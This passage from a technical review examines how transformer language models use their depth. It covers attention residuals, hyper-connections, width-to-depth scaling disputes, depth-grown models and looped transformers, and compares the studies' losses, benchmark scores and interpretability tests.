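The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each sublayer learns its own vector q, which determines how it weights the outputs. The vector q is the same for every token, but the outputs differ, so the weights can too. Wang and colleagues set every q to zero at the start of training, which gives all the outputs equal weight. The average is then the ordinary sum divided by a constant, and normalisation removes the constant. The model therefore starts out as a pre-norm transformer, and the weights become unequal as it learns q.

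In the earlier example with independent vectors, the stream entering layer 64 is eight times as long as any single output in it. Suppose instead that the layer gives half its weight to one output and divides the rest equally among the other 63. The chosen output then has length 0.5, while the others combined have length of about 0.06. A layer near the top could read "Texas" almost undiluted, even if a layer near the bottom had written it.

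Hyper-connections work differently. The model keeps several residual streams side by side, four in these experiments, each with the model's full width. With H for a table whose columns are the four streams, a sublayer F updates it by

next H = HA + F(Norm(Hα))βᵀ

The four numbers in α combine the streams into the single vector that the sublayer reads. The four in β determine how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives, and the 4 × 4 matrix A mixes the streams. Each of these numbers has a learned fixed part and a part that depends on the current token. With one stream and all the numbers set to 1, the rule is the same as in a pre-norm transformer. The sublayers are no wider than before, so the extra streams add only 0.3 million parameters to a model of 405 million.

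Separate streams let a model set a result aside. A lower layer could write "Texas" mainly to one stream, the next twenty layers could write mainly to the others, and a higher layer could then read "Texas" from the stream they had left alone. In both designs, the loss fell as the models became deeper and narrower:

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 |
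| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

With attention residuals, the loss was only 0.008 lower than with the pre-norm design at 16 layers, but 0.064 lower at 32. For hyper-connections, the difference grew from 0.030 to 0.083. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers. These differences are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a steady trend.

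Two confounding factors could have favoured the deeper models. First, deeper models are narrower, so fewer of their parameters are in the token tables and more are in the layers. The layers hold 345 million parameters in the 70-layer model and 284 million in the 16-layer one. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with about 300 million parameters in the layers at every depth. Both designs still improved with depth, even though the total size fell. Second, deeper models do slightly more computation per token. By the formulas in *DepthBench*, a 32-layer model does about 7% more in training than a 16-layer one. But the deeper pre-norm models also did more computation, and they got worse with depth.

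Wang and colleagues also found gains beyond web text when they measured how much probability the models gave to reference answers on tests of coding, science and mathematics. Deeper models with attention residuals or hyper-connections generally gave these answers more probability, most clearly in science and mathematics. However, a model can give a correct solution more probability without being able to produce it.

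Access to earlier layers is probably not enough by itself for a model to benefit consistently from depth. In mixture-of-depths attention, another of the ten designs, each attention sublayer can also use the keys and values that earlier layers computed for the same token. This model had 48 million more parameters than the pre-norm model but did not benefit consistently from depth. It still passes the ordinary sum from layer to layer, so dilution may have limited it.

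### Whether the added layers do more

A lower loss doesn't show how the extra layers help, so Wang and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test on their 32-layer models and also swapped pairs of layers. They excluded the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every design, and counted how many of the remaining pairs showed a large effect.

| Share of layer pairs where | Pre-norm | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals |
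|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping one changes the later one's update by more than 45% | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| Swapping the two changes the loss by more than 15% | 8% | 35% | 46% |

If the later layers all made similar estimates that the model averaged, their order would hardly matter. The results are therefore evidence against pure ensemble averaging in the two new designs, though the connections between layers may explain part of the effect. In a model with attention residuals, each sublayer has learned to select the outputs of particular earlier sublayers. Swapping two layers disrupts this selection, so the loss could rise even if the two layers do similar work.

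Wang and colleagues also found that the model's internal state changes more, and less smoothly, from layer to layer in these designs. But for attention residuals, they measured the weighted average that a layer reads. That average can change abruptly just because two successive layers select different earlier outputs, so a large change does not show that either layer computed much.

Hyper-connections look much like the pre-norm design in other tests. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers, accuracy on an easy science test depended mostly on the first layer in both designs. With attention residuals, it depended on a wider range of layers, especially the first and the last. The logit lens shows both hyper-connections and the pre-norm design approaching the final prediction smoothly, while attention residuals approach it more irregularly. Yet hyper-connections had the lowest loss of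 the three and improved with depth. A smooth approach to the final prediction, or little damage from removing a layer, is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to make good use of its depth.

The study did not include questions with a known number of hops, so it leaves open whether the deeper models take more steps in sequence or take the same steps with less interference from everything else in the residual stream. Either would lower the loss and make the order of the layers matter more, but only taking more steps would be additional composition.

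### Larger models and cheaper versions

Wang and colleagues compared 1.6-billion-parameter models with 28, 40 and 54 layers, trained on 32 billion tokens. Models with attention residuals still improved with depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear improvement, and one hyper-connection run at 500 million parameters had already failed when its gradients exploded. Wang and colleagues attribute this to hyper-connections' sensitivity to training settings. That is plausible, since they did not tune the learning rate at 1.6 billion parameters, but they have not shown that tuning would restore the improvement with depth.

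Extra layers also take more time and memory. For a 4,096-token prompt, going from 16 to 70 layers raises arithmetic operations from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion and more than doubles the memory for stored keys and values. Measured GPU time rises more sharply than the operation count because the layers have to run in order and the smaller matrices use the hardware less efficiently. Hyper-connections were the slowest design measured, although they add less than 1% to the operation count at 70 layers, according to the formulas in *DepthBench*. Full attention residuals needed the most memory because the model has to keep the full-width output of every sublayer, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out.

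Block attention residuals store fewer vectors by adding up the outputs within each block of neighbouring sublayers. Later layers then attend to these sums. Raschka notes in *attention residuals* that large experiments use about eight blocks. With that many blocks, an 80-layer model would store about nine vectors per token, including the embedding, rather than 161.

In *DepthBench*, the block version reached its lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, and the loss rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the attention weights. Near the bottom of the model, the sublayers gave almost no weight to the current block's running sum and read the embedding instead. This happened in 2 layers of the 16-layer model and 8 layers of the 32-layer model. Layers that all read the embedding work in parallel, so stacking them adds no sequential steps.

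Even so, the block version with 20 layers had a slightly lower loss than full attention residuals with 32. A design that gains more from depth is therefore not necessarily better at practical depths.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), the more stable version of hyper-connections, also did not improve steadily with depth. The best mHC model had 24 layers. mHC requires the entries of A to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to about 1. This keeps the streams from growing out of control under repeated mixing, but it also makes them more alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% from the other, every mixing step reduces the difference between them by a fifth, leaving only about 1% after 20 steps. Wang and colleagues found that the mixing in mHC preserved the equivalent of about 1.5 independent streams out of four, compared with 2.5 to 2.8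 in the original design.

Developers of large models have mostly adopted the versions that use fewer resources. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, as built on attention residuals, and Wang and colleagues took the number of blocks in their experiments from its technical report. That report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, but that gain also reflects a new attention mechanism, a sparser mixture of experts and better training data. *DepthBench* lists DeepSeek V4 among the models with multiple residual streams. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses block attention residuals, with eight sublayers per block.

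The gain from the residual connections alone is smaller. Chen and colleagues at Kimi found that the block version matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. This result shows that the connections help at a given depth, but not that the models should be deeper.

### The best ratio of width to depth

Researchers also disagree about how the shape of a pre-norm model should change as it grows. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that most of the extra parameters should go into width. In their account, the best depth grows as the 0.12 power of training compute and the best width as the 0.34 power. With 100 times the compute, a model should then be 4.8 times as wide but have only 1.7 times as many layers. They also argue that loss rises beyond a critical depth of about

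2.43 ln(width) layers

because the gradient fades on its way down and the lowest layers learn too little. This gives a limit of 15 layers at a width of 512 and 22 at a width of 8,192. By this standard, Llama 3 70B, which has that width and 80 layers, is more than three times too deep.

Fahim and Karim trained 30 pre-norm models. These are the losses of the larger ones, where each row compares models of roughly equal size:

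| Parameters | Number of layers and loss |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12: 2.847; 24: 2.821; 48: 2.839; 64: 2.897; 80: 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16: 2.553; 24: 2.534; 40: 2.519; 56: 2.585; 72: 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32: 2.298; 64: 2.417 |

These runs are good evidence that a pre-norm model can be too deep for its size. At 1 billion parameters, going from 24 layers to 48 lowered the aspect ratio from 75 to 27 and raised the loss by 0.018. This agrees well with *DepthBench*, where a similar change in shape raised the pre-norm model's loss by 0.023.

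The runs do not support the proposed limit. The best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, but the formula allows only 19 at its width. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the best depth grew by a factor of 1.7 and the best width by 1.4, the opposite of what the limit implies, although five shapes per size are too few to establish a trend. The main small-scale evidence for the limit is also weak. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Each shape was run only once, so the rise at 24 layers could easily be chance.

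Fahim and Karim's own gradient measurements imply a much higher limit. They define the critical depth by how far the gradient travels before it fades to about 37% of its strength. They found that this distance was close to 2.06 × width^0.44, a formula that fit much better than a logarithm. It gives a limit of 32 layers at a width of 512 and about 109 at a width of 8,192, so all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would fall within the limit.

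A more basic problem is that Fahim and Karim derived the exponents of 0.12 and 0.34 rather than fitting them to their runs, and the derivation sets the penalty for excess depth to zero. The loss then depends only on the total number of parameters, so all shapes of a given size are equally good. With their constants, their final formula also gives an exponent of 0.28 for both depth and width, which implies that the two should grow in proportion.

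The inverse-depth fit by Liu and colleagues similarly implies that depth should grow roughly in proportion to width, so the best aspect ratio stays about the same at every size. The fit has one term that falls roughly as the inverse of width and another that falls roughly as the inverse of depth, and for a fixed number of parameters, their sum is lowest when depth and width keep this proportion. With their exact exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.2 for depth, a model ten times as wide should have about 6.6 times as many layers. Fahim and Karim's exponents give 2.3 times as many.

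Liu and colleagues fitted their formula to the Chinchilla models, most of which grew deeper and wider together, so the fit contains little information about extreme ratios of depth to width. In their formula, adding layers at the same width always lowers the loss. Fahim and Karim trained models with extreme ratios and included a penalty for excess depth in their formula, so it can describe a loss that rises as layers are added.

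Fahim and Karim's runs give some support to a depth limit that hardly depends on width. At both 1 and 3 billion parameters, the loss rose markedly somewhere between 40 and 64 layers. This could be a property of pre-norm models or a result of the training settings. Fahim and Karim used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every model. Wang and colleagues found that the best rate was the same for every shape of a given design, but for their pre-norm models it was 0.002. Tuned runs at several billion parameters, with more than one random seed, would show which explanation is right.

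Near the optimum, the exact shape makes little difference. The 1-billion-parameter models with 12 and 48 layers differ in loss by only 0.008. Developers also choose relatively wide models, with aspect ratios of 128 for GPT-3 and 102 for Llama 3 70B. Speed is one reason to do so. Petty and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count, training time per step grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They recommend making models shallower than usual, since this can save a great deal of time for a small loss in quality.

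## Growing, looping and other ways to put later layers to work

The architecture, the training objective or the training procedure could explain why models don't use more of their depth on harder problems. The cause matters most for models that reason by running some of their layers several times instead of writing out text. Csordás and colleagues argue that such models are fundamentally flawed if the cause is the objective of predicting every next token, but may be the solution if it is the architecture.

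### Learning arithmetic from scratch

Csordás and colleagues looked for the cause in small models trained only on the arithmetic problems in DeepMind Math, a set of computer-generated questions and answers. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a design they had helped develop. MoEUT shares weights across layers, so if it learns to multiply in one layer, it can also multiply in others. It uses mixtures of experts to make up for having fewer separate weights. Both models had 244 million parameters.

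They trained each design twice, once to predict the whole text and once to predict only the answers. The numbers in a generated question are random, so no amount of computation can predict them well, and trying to do so may use up capacity. All four models did well on problems like those in training. On longer multiplication and division problems, their accuracies were:

| Design | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
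|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Csordás and colleagues then applied residual erasure to four problems. In every model, later steps of a calculation used later layers, a pattern they had not seen in pretrained Llama and Qwen models. The effect was strongest in the MoEUT model trained only on answers. So neither the standard architecture nor the need to predict random text is enough to prevent a model from using later layers for later steps. The training data may matter more, because almost every answer in a set of arithmetic problems benefits from a chain of steps, while most tokens in ordinary text do not.

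This evidence is weak, since it comes from inspecting a few examples by eye. Using more of the depth also didn't guarantee higher accuracy. The MoEUT model trained on whole texts used more of its depth than its standard counterpart, but had the lowest accuracy of the four models.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model did not have the same effect. Csordás and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B for 10,000 steps on the same kind of arithmetic. In individual problems, all the numbers still stopped mattering at about the same layer. Skipping a later layer at earlier tokens did have a larger effect on later tokens than before, but in individual problems this change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Computing the loss only on answers made no difference. Pretraining seems to fix much of how a model uses its layers, although Curth and colleagues did change this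 with full fine-tuning of older, smaller models.

### Growing a model from the middle

Depth growth starts training with a shallow model and adds layers along the way by copying existing ones. It tests the training procedure more directly, because the finished model has the same architecture and objective as an ordinary one. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues compare LIDAS, their variant of MIDAS, with the original, which Saunshi and colleagues published in 2024.

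Their largest model starts with four layers and grows to 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. Five times during training, the method copies four layers from the middle, together with the optimiser's stored statistics for them, and inserts the copies into the stack. The copies diverge from the originals as training continues. Each stage is longer than the last, from about 8,000 steps for the four-layer model to about 49,000 for the full model, which then trains for 30,000 more as the learning rate falls.

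The two methods differ in which layers they copy. When an eight-layer model grows to twelve, they produce these stacks, where each number shows which old layer a new layer comes from and brackets mark the copies:

MIDAS: 1 2 3 4 (1 2 3 4) 5 6 7 8

LIDAS: 1 2 3 4 5 6 (3 4 5 6) 7 8

MIDAS always copies a whole block of four. With two blocks, neither is in the exact middle, so it copies the lower one. LIDAS takes the four middle layers even if they belong to different blocks. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, including one trained with LayerNorm Scaling:

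| Training method | Loss | Maths word problems | Word problems after extra maths training | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.75 | 23.28 | 34.84 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 24.01 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 24.60 | 47.34 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 17.84 | 44.38 |

The scores are percentages. The primitives are small artificial tasks, such as copying a word from a list or finding the value of a variable after several assignments. Both growth methods roughly matched the ordinary model's loss with about 22% less training compute, and scored higher on both kinds of reasoning. But LIDAS's advantage on word problems shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3 after the models trained further on mathematical web pages. Growth may therefore help a model learn mathematics from limited data more than it raises the level the model can reach.

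The grown models also relied more on their later layers, with higher depth scores than the ordinary model on both MATH and MQuAKE. When the researchers used the tuned lens to read answers to variable-assignment questions from each layer, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer. Only the training procedure differed, so the pre-norm architecture does not necessarily leave late layers idle. A higher average depth score does not mean that a model uses more layers for harder problems.

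Swapping layers gives some idea of what the grown models learned. Swapping two neighbouring groups of four layers in the middle did little damage to a grown model but much more to the ordinary one. With groups of eight, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance, while the grown models stayed above it. But reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt the grown models more than swapping pairs of layers did, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks. The layers within each block also had different roles. The third layer drew directly on nearly all the layers below, and skipping the second had a particularly large effect on it.

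The layers in a block therefore seem to compose, while the blocks are partly interchangeable. The blocks could be interchangeable because each one refines the same estimate, or because each one follows one link in a chain of facts and every link requires the same operation. Swapping blocks doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When depth use and reasoning come apart

LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on reasoning primitives by 9.5 points but lowered the depth score. The model using it reached its final accuracy at an earlier layer than the ordinary model and did worse on word problems. A model can therefore improve on the primitives, many of which need only one lookup, without a higher depth score.

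Developers still try to make late layers more effective by changing the normalisation. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an 88-layer model with 320 billion parameters that uses a design called SplitNorm. At the start of each layer, it replaces the residual stream with a normalised copy:

z = Norm(h)

h′ = z + Norm(Attention(z))

next h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

IQuest-Q1 uses SplitNorm, which resets the length of the residual stream at every layer, whereas a pre-norm transformer leaves the stream itself unnormalized. Resetting the length keeps later layers' contributions from becoming small relative to the stream, but it also makes earlier results fade faster as new ones are added. IQuest-Q1 needed about half the training compute of a design based on Qwen 3 to reach the same loss. The two designs also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much SplitNorm contributed.

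### Running the same layers again

Depth growth encourages layers to repeat a computation, while a looped model has to repeat it. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) writes the basic design as

h₀ = P(x)

next h = F(h), repeated R times

prediction = G(h)

P prepares the input x, F is the group of layers the model repeats, and G produces the output. P and G can also contain ordinary layers. If F has four layers and runs six times, the model applies 24 layers in sequence but stores the weights for only four. It still needs roughly as much compute as a 24-layer model.

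Each pass also lets the model use the facts and skills in the repeated layers again, but one pass need not correspond to one hop. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that a pass updates all token positions at once, so it can advance several steps in parallel, as in the example of following links in pairs.

Two studies from 2025 did much to revive the idea of looping layers. According to *SMELT* (2026), Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models had worse perplexity than ordinary models with the same compute, but did disproportionately well on reasoning. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two ordinary layers at each end and four repeated layers between them. During training, they randomly varied the number of passes through the repeated layers, averaging 32, which is equivalent to 132 layers in sequence. The Ouro models repeat their whole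 stack of layers. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes them as two to three times as parameter-efficient as ordinary models, but that measure doesn't include the compute used by the extra passes.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared looped models with ordinary ones of the same width. Their scores for the full-size ordinary model differ slightly from the earlier ones:

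| Separate layers | Layers run | Arrangement | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 12 | 12 | Ordinary | 2.01 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12 | 24 | All twelve run twice | 2.07 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| 12 | 24 | Middle four run four times | 2.05 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 4 | Ordinary | 2.29 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 24 | All four run six times | 2.12 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

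Going from 12 to 24 ordinary layers more than doubled the score on word problems but did not improve results on the primitives. Looping improved results on the primitives at both sizes, but both looped models with 12 separate layers had a higher loss than the ordinary 12-layer model, even though they ran twice as many layers. None of the looped models came close to the full-size model on word problems, which also require knowledge of language and arithmetic that a model has to store in its weights.

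Two of these looped models, the one with four separate layers and the one that repeats its middle four, had higher depth scores than the ordinary 24-layer model. They also showed the same four-layer cycle as the grown models, with one layer in each cycle drawing on most of the earlier layers. Both scored low on word problems, which is another sign that a high depth score does not make a model better at reasoning in general.

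Kapl and colleagues also fine-tuned models on questions where finding a variable's value takes one or two hops. With 64 examples, LIDAS and the model that repeats its middle layers were above chance, while the ordinary model was near chance even with 128. On two-hop questions, the model with repeated middle layers became the most accurate once it had enough examples. These results are encouraging evidence for composition, because the second hop needs the same kind of lookup as the first, and a repeated or copied layer already provides that lookup at a later depth, but they do not show that each hop took a separate pass.

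Growing and looping also work together. Running four middle layers of a grown model again at test time raised its accuracy on one copying task by up to a factor of two, although the model had never trained with loops. The first repeat helped most, and more than two usually gave no further benefit. Ordinary models rarely gained from repeats, but they could learn to. Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block once during the last, math-heavy part of training. Compared with the same training without a repeat, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.6% to 12.6% in the ordinary model and from 13.3% to 17.4% in LIDAS.

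### What a second pass is worth at equal cost

A fair comparison has to account for the compute that loops use. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) does this with models that all run 20 layers in sequence, 16 of which consist of a block that the model runs one, two, four or eight times. According to *SMELT*, the results imply that r passes through a block are worth about

r^0.46

blocks with their own weights. If repeating a block were as good as adding a new one, the exponent would be 1. With 0.46, two passes are worth about 1.4 separate blocks and eight passes about 2.6. A second pass adds something, but much less than a new set of layers.

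The looped models in that study had fewer parameters, which could explain the loss. *SMELT* corrects for this with mixture-of-experts models, where adding experts increases the parameter count but hardly changes the compute per token. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model also has 12 layers but runs the middle six twice, so each token goes through 18 layers of computation. To match the ordinary model's compute and parameter count, it has a width of 1,056 and 288 experts per layer. *SMELT* also adjusts the attention heads so that both models store about the same amount of keys and values.

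They scaled this recipe up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the token tables, which makes it one of the largest looped language models with published results. The looped design reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute, depending on the compute budget and the share of experts in use. It gained most on code and long texts. Two passes were better than three or four, because the model had to be made narrower to offset each extra pass.

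Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoopTitan* that the repetition itself contributes almost nothing. Besides repeating layers, a model built on this recipe is deeper and narrower than the ordinary one, has smaller experts and adds only half of each looped layer's output to the residual stream. They therefore built a control that has all these other features but doesn't share weights between layers. The looped model passes twice through six middle layers with 88 experts each, while the control has twelve separate middle layers with 44 experts each. Both run 18 layers, with about the same parameter count and compute.

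At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model had a loss about 0.6% lower than the ordinary 12-layer model. The control had a slightly lower loss still, but the difference was within the noise. Most of the gain came from making the stack deeper and narrower. The result was similar at 3 billion parameters. When Tian and colleagues gave the looped model extra compute instead of making it narrower, a deeper model without shared weights still achieved 90% of the looped model's gain.

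Switching the ordinary model from AdamW to Muon, an optimiser that keeps the size of weight updates more even across layers, lowered the loss 3.7 times as much as the whole looped recipe had under AdamW. Tian and colleagues also prove that halving the looped layers' output is equivalent to halving the initial values and learning rate of those layers' output weights while doubling their weight-decay coefficient. Halving the output helped under AdamW but not under Muon. Some of the apparent benefit of the architecture may therefore come from training the layers at more suitable rates.

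*SMELT* and *LoopTitan* differ on whether ordinary layers could do the same job as looped ones. In *SMELT*, an unlooped 18-layer model was worse than a 12-layer one, while *LoopTitan* found the opposite. *LoopTitan*'s main models trained on about 25 tokens per active parameter, compared with up to about 1,000 in *SMELT*, and the data and learning-rate schedules also differed. Repetition may therefore still help in long training runs. But *LoopTitan*'s control is the better test of repetition, because it keeps the number of layers run and the width the same.

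### Whether loops compose or refine

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, tested whether extra passes do new work in their own 543-million-parameter model, Sona. It has 16 ordinary layers followed by two blocks, each of which runs four times. A learned signal tells the block which pass it is on. They measured the loss on solutions to mathematics problems while changing what ran after the ordinary layers:

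| What runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| The first pass, once | 2.64 |
| The first pass, eight times | 1.96 |
| The first four passes, then four repeats of the fourth | 2.00 |
| The full sequence, with four passes through each block | 1.22 |

Dau and colleagues compare the second and third rows and conclude that additional "distinct" passes contribute essentially nothing. They found a similar result in two other checkpoints of the model, including one after reinforcement learning. The usual test would compare only the first and last rows and credit the whole improvement of 1.43 to depth.

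The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that the model gains nothing from treating its first four passes differently. The first three rows use the same block with the same weights, so the second and third differ mainly in the signal for the pass number. Looping may still account for the 0.68 drop in loss from running the same pass eight times instead of once, since each repeat started from the output of the last.

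Another explanation is that Sona's output step had only received a residual stream after eight passes, and worked badly on anything else. Rescaling the confidence of the predictions removed about a quarter of the gap between one pass and eight. In another checkpoint, 1,000 further training steps with a random number of passes reduced the gap from 1.40 to 0.12. Sona had also completed well under half of its planned training, so its results are weak evidence of what a fully trained looped model can do.

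Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of passes, makes more use of them. In tests by Dau and colleagues, its loss was 1.83 lower with 32 passes than with one, but almost all the improvement came in the first 16. The contribution of each pass shrank from 92% of the residual stream's length to about 2%. When they added noise to the stream, each further pass reduced the noise's effect by about 11%. Huginn therefore settles towards a stable state, as expected of a model that refines an estimate.

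Settling doesn't rule out composition. In the example of following eight links in pairs, the stream also stops changing once every token has reached the end of the chain. A better test would be whether Huginn takes more passes to settle on questions with more hops.

The second pass in the *SMELT* models looks partly like refinement too. In the largest model, the same layer's contributions on the two passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.16 for different layers. The second contribution was typically larger, and each attention head mostly attended to the same tokens on both passes. The researchers conclude that the second pass amplifies the first.

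One attention head behaved differently on a task that requires closing brackets in the right order. On the first pass, it put 60% of its attention on the start of the text, where attention often goes when nothing else is relevant to a head, and 24% on the answers to earlier examples. On the second pass, it put 2% on the start and 85% on the answers. The head seems to use information from the first pass to find the relevant examples, which looks more like composition than amplification. But the researchers chose this head because removing it hurt performance on this task the most, so it is probably not typical.

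*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reviews similar evidence from other models. Looped language models often approach fixed points or repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once, and the evidence that they carry out a hidden chain of thought is mixed. Looping can help models generalise to new multi-hop questions, but the benefit depends on where the extra computation happens. On balance, looped models can compose computation when a task repeats the same operation, but on ordinary text they seem mostly to refine what they have already computed.

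### Sending late results back to early layers

A looped model lets lower layers use results from higher ones by running the layers again. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, instead add those results directly to the residual stream at a lower layer, without changing the model's weights. Their preferred signal is the difference between the stream at a deep layer s and an earlier layer d:

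Δ = h_s − h_d

One method sums the contributions of the layers between an early layer and a deep one, rescales the sum, and adds it to the residual stream at layer d. In Gemma 3 4B, this lowered perplexity by 7.8%, compared with 3.8% for adding the deep layer's whole stream. Adding another copy of the early layer's own stream slightly raised perplexity, so the benefit comes from what the later layers computed.

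They then trained a small network to choose which differences to send back, where to add them and how strongly. This raised average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points, and by 4.7 points on multi-hop questions. One version runs the model again on the same tokens, so part of its gain could come from the extra pass. Another sends results from earlier tokens to lower layers at later tokens. It keeps most of the gain and adds only 2% to 8% to generation time.

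These results qualify the finding that the second half of a model computes little that later tokens use. What late layers compute may have little effect because few layers can read it, even when it is useful. The larger gain on multi-hop questions suggests that some of it would help the model compose if more layers could read it. But perplexity also fell on ordinary text, so lower layers may simply benefit from a better summary of what came before.
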